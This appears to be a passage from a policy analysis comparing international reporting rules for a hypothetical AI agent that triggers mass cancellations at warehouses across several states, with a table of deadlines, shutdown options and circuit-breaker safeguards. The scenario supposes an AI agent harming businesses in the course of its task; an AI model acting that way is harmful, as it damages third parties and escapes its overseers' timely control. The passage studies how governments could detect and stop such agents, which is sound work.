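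In the next table, the developer-only rule uses Ortega's 24-hour deadline. The affected-state rule uses the IHR's limits of 48 hours to assess the event and 24 hours to notify. The combined rule uses NIS2's staged deadlines and gives the other states 24 hours to answer.

| State | Developer-only rule | Affected-state rule | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (developer) | The developer tells A's government by Saturday, 12:00. A need not tell anyone. | No duty | Have developers search their records by Wednesday, 14:00, suspend the agent if they find it, and share the relevant logs |
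| B (deployer) | No duty | No duty | Make the company stop the agent within 24 hours of learning who it is, so by Friday, 12:00, if C supplies the name at its deadline |
| C (hosting) | No duty | No duty | Preserve records at once and identify the customer by Thursday, 12:00 |
| D (affected) | No duty | Notify by Thursday, 14:00 | Early warning by Tuesday, 14:00; fuller report by Thursday, 14:00 |
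| E (affected) | No duty | Notify by Saturday, 10:00 | Early warning by Thursday, 10:00; fuller report by Saturday, 10:00 |

Under the developer-only rule, A's government might not hear of the agent until five days after the first cancellations, and D and E might never learn what had happened. Under the affected-state rule, nobody would have to identify the agent, but D could still comply if it warned no one until Thursday, after the agent had reached E.

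The combined rule gives E a warning 18 hours before its own trouble starts, provided the secretariat passes on D's message immediately. If the message names the type of booking software, warehouses in E can watch for mass cancellations or take the software offline.

The combined rule also faces the objection that an affected state would waste time looking for a system that only somebody else can switch off. The objection is sound if D must follow the trail from one country to the next, because C would have until Thursday noon to name the customer and B until Friday noon to stop the agent. If D's early warning goes to every contact point at once, A's developers would have until Wednesday afternoon to check whether any of their agents had contacted the warehouses. The agent's developer could then suspend it directly, almost two days sooner. Checking for contact with one set of internet addresses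 on one Monday is also much easier than reviewing everything an agent has done.

A government could abuse such searches by sending a false warning to find out what a foreign company's customers were doing. Developers should therefore hand over only matching records, and their own government should check the request first.

The faster route fails if the company in B downloaded the model and runs it without the developer's involvement. B and C would then be the only states able to stop the agent, and Friday noon would be the realistic deadline. Ortega leaves such models for later work but suggests that whoever hosts them might have to report.

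According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the companies that signed the call have promised shutdown mechanisms. These would help once somebody knew which agent to stop. Until then, a developer could only suspend a whole model, which might interrupt hospitals and other users unconnected to the incident.

Some events will be too fast for any of these deadlines. Gomez and colleagues cite the stock market crash of May 2010, when automated trading briefly erased nearly a trillion dollars in value within fifteen minutes. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move too far. Booking software at the warehouses in D could similarly block mass cancellations until a person approves them. This safeguard would take effect on Monday morning, six hours before D's contact point heard of the problem.
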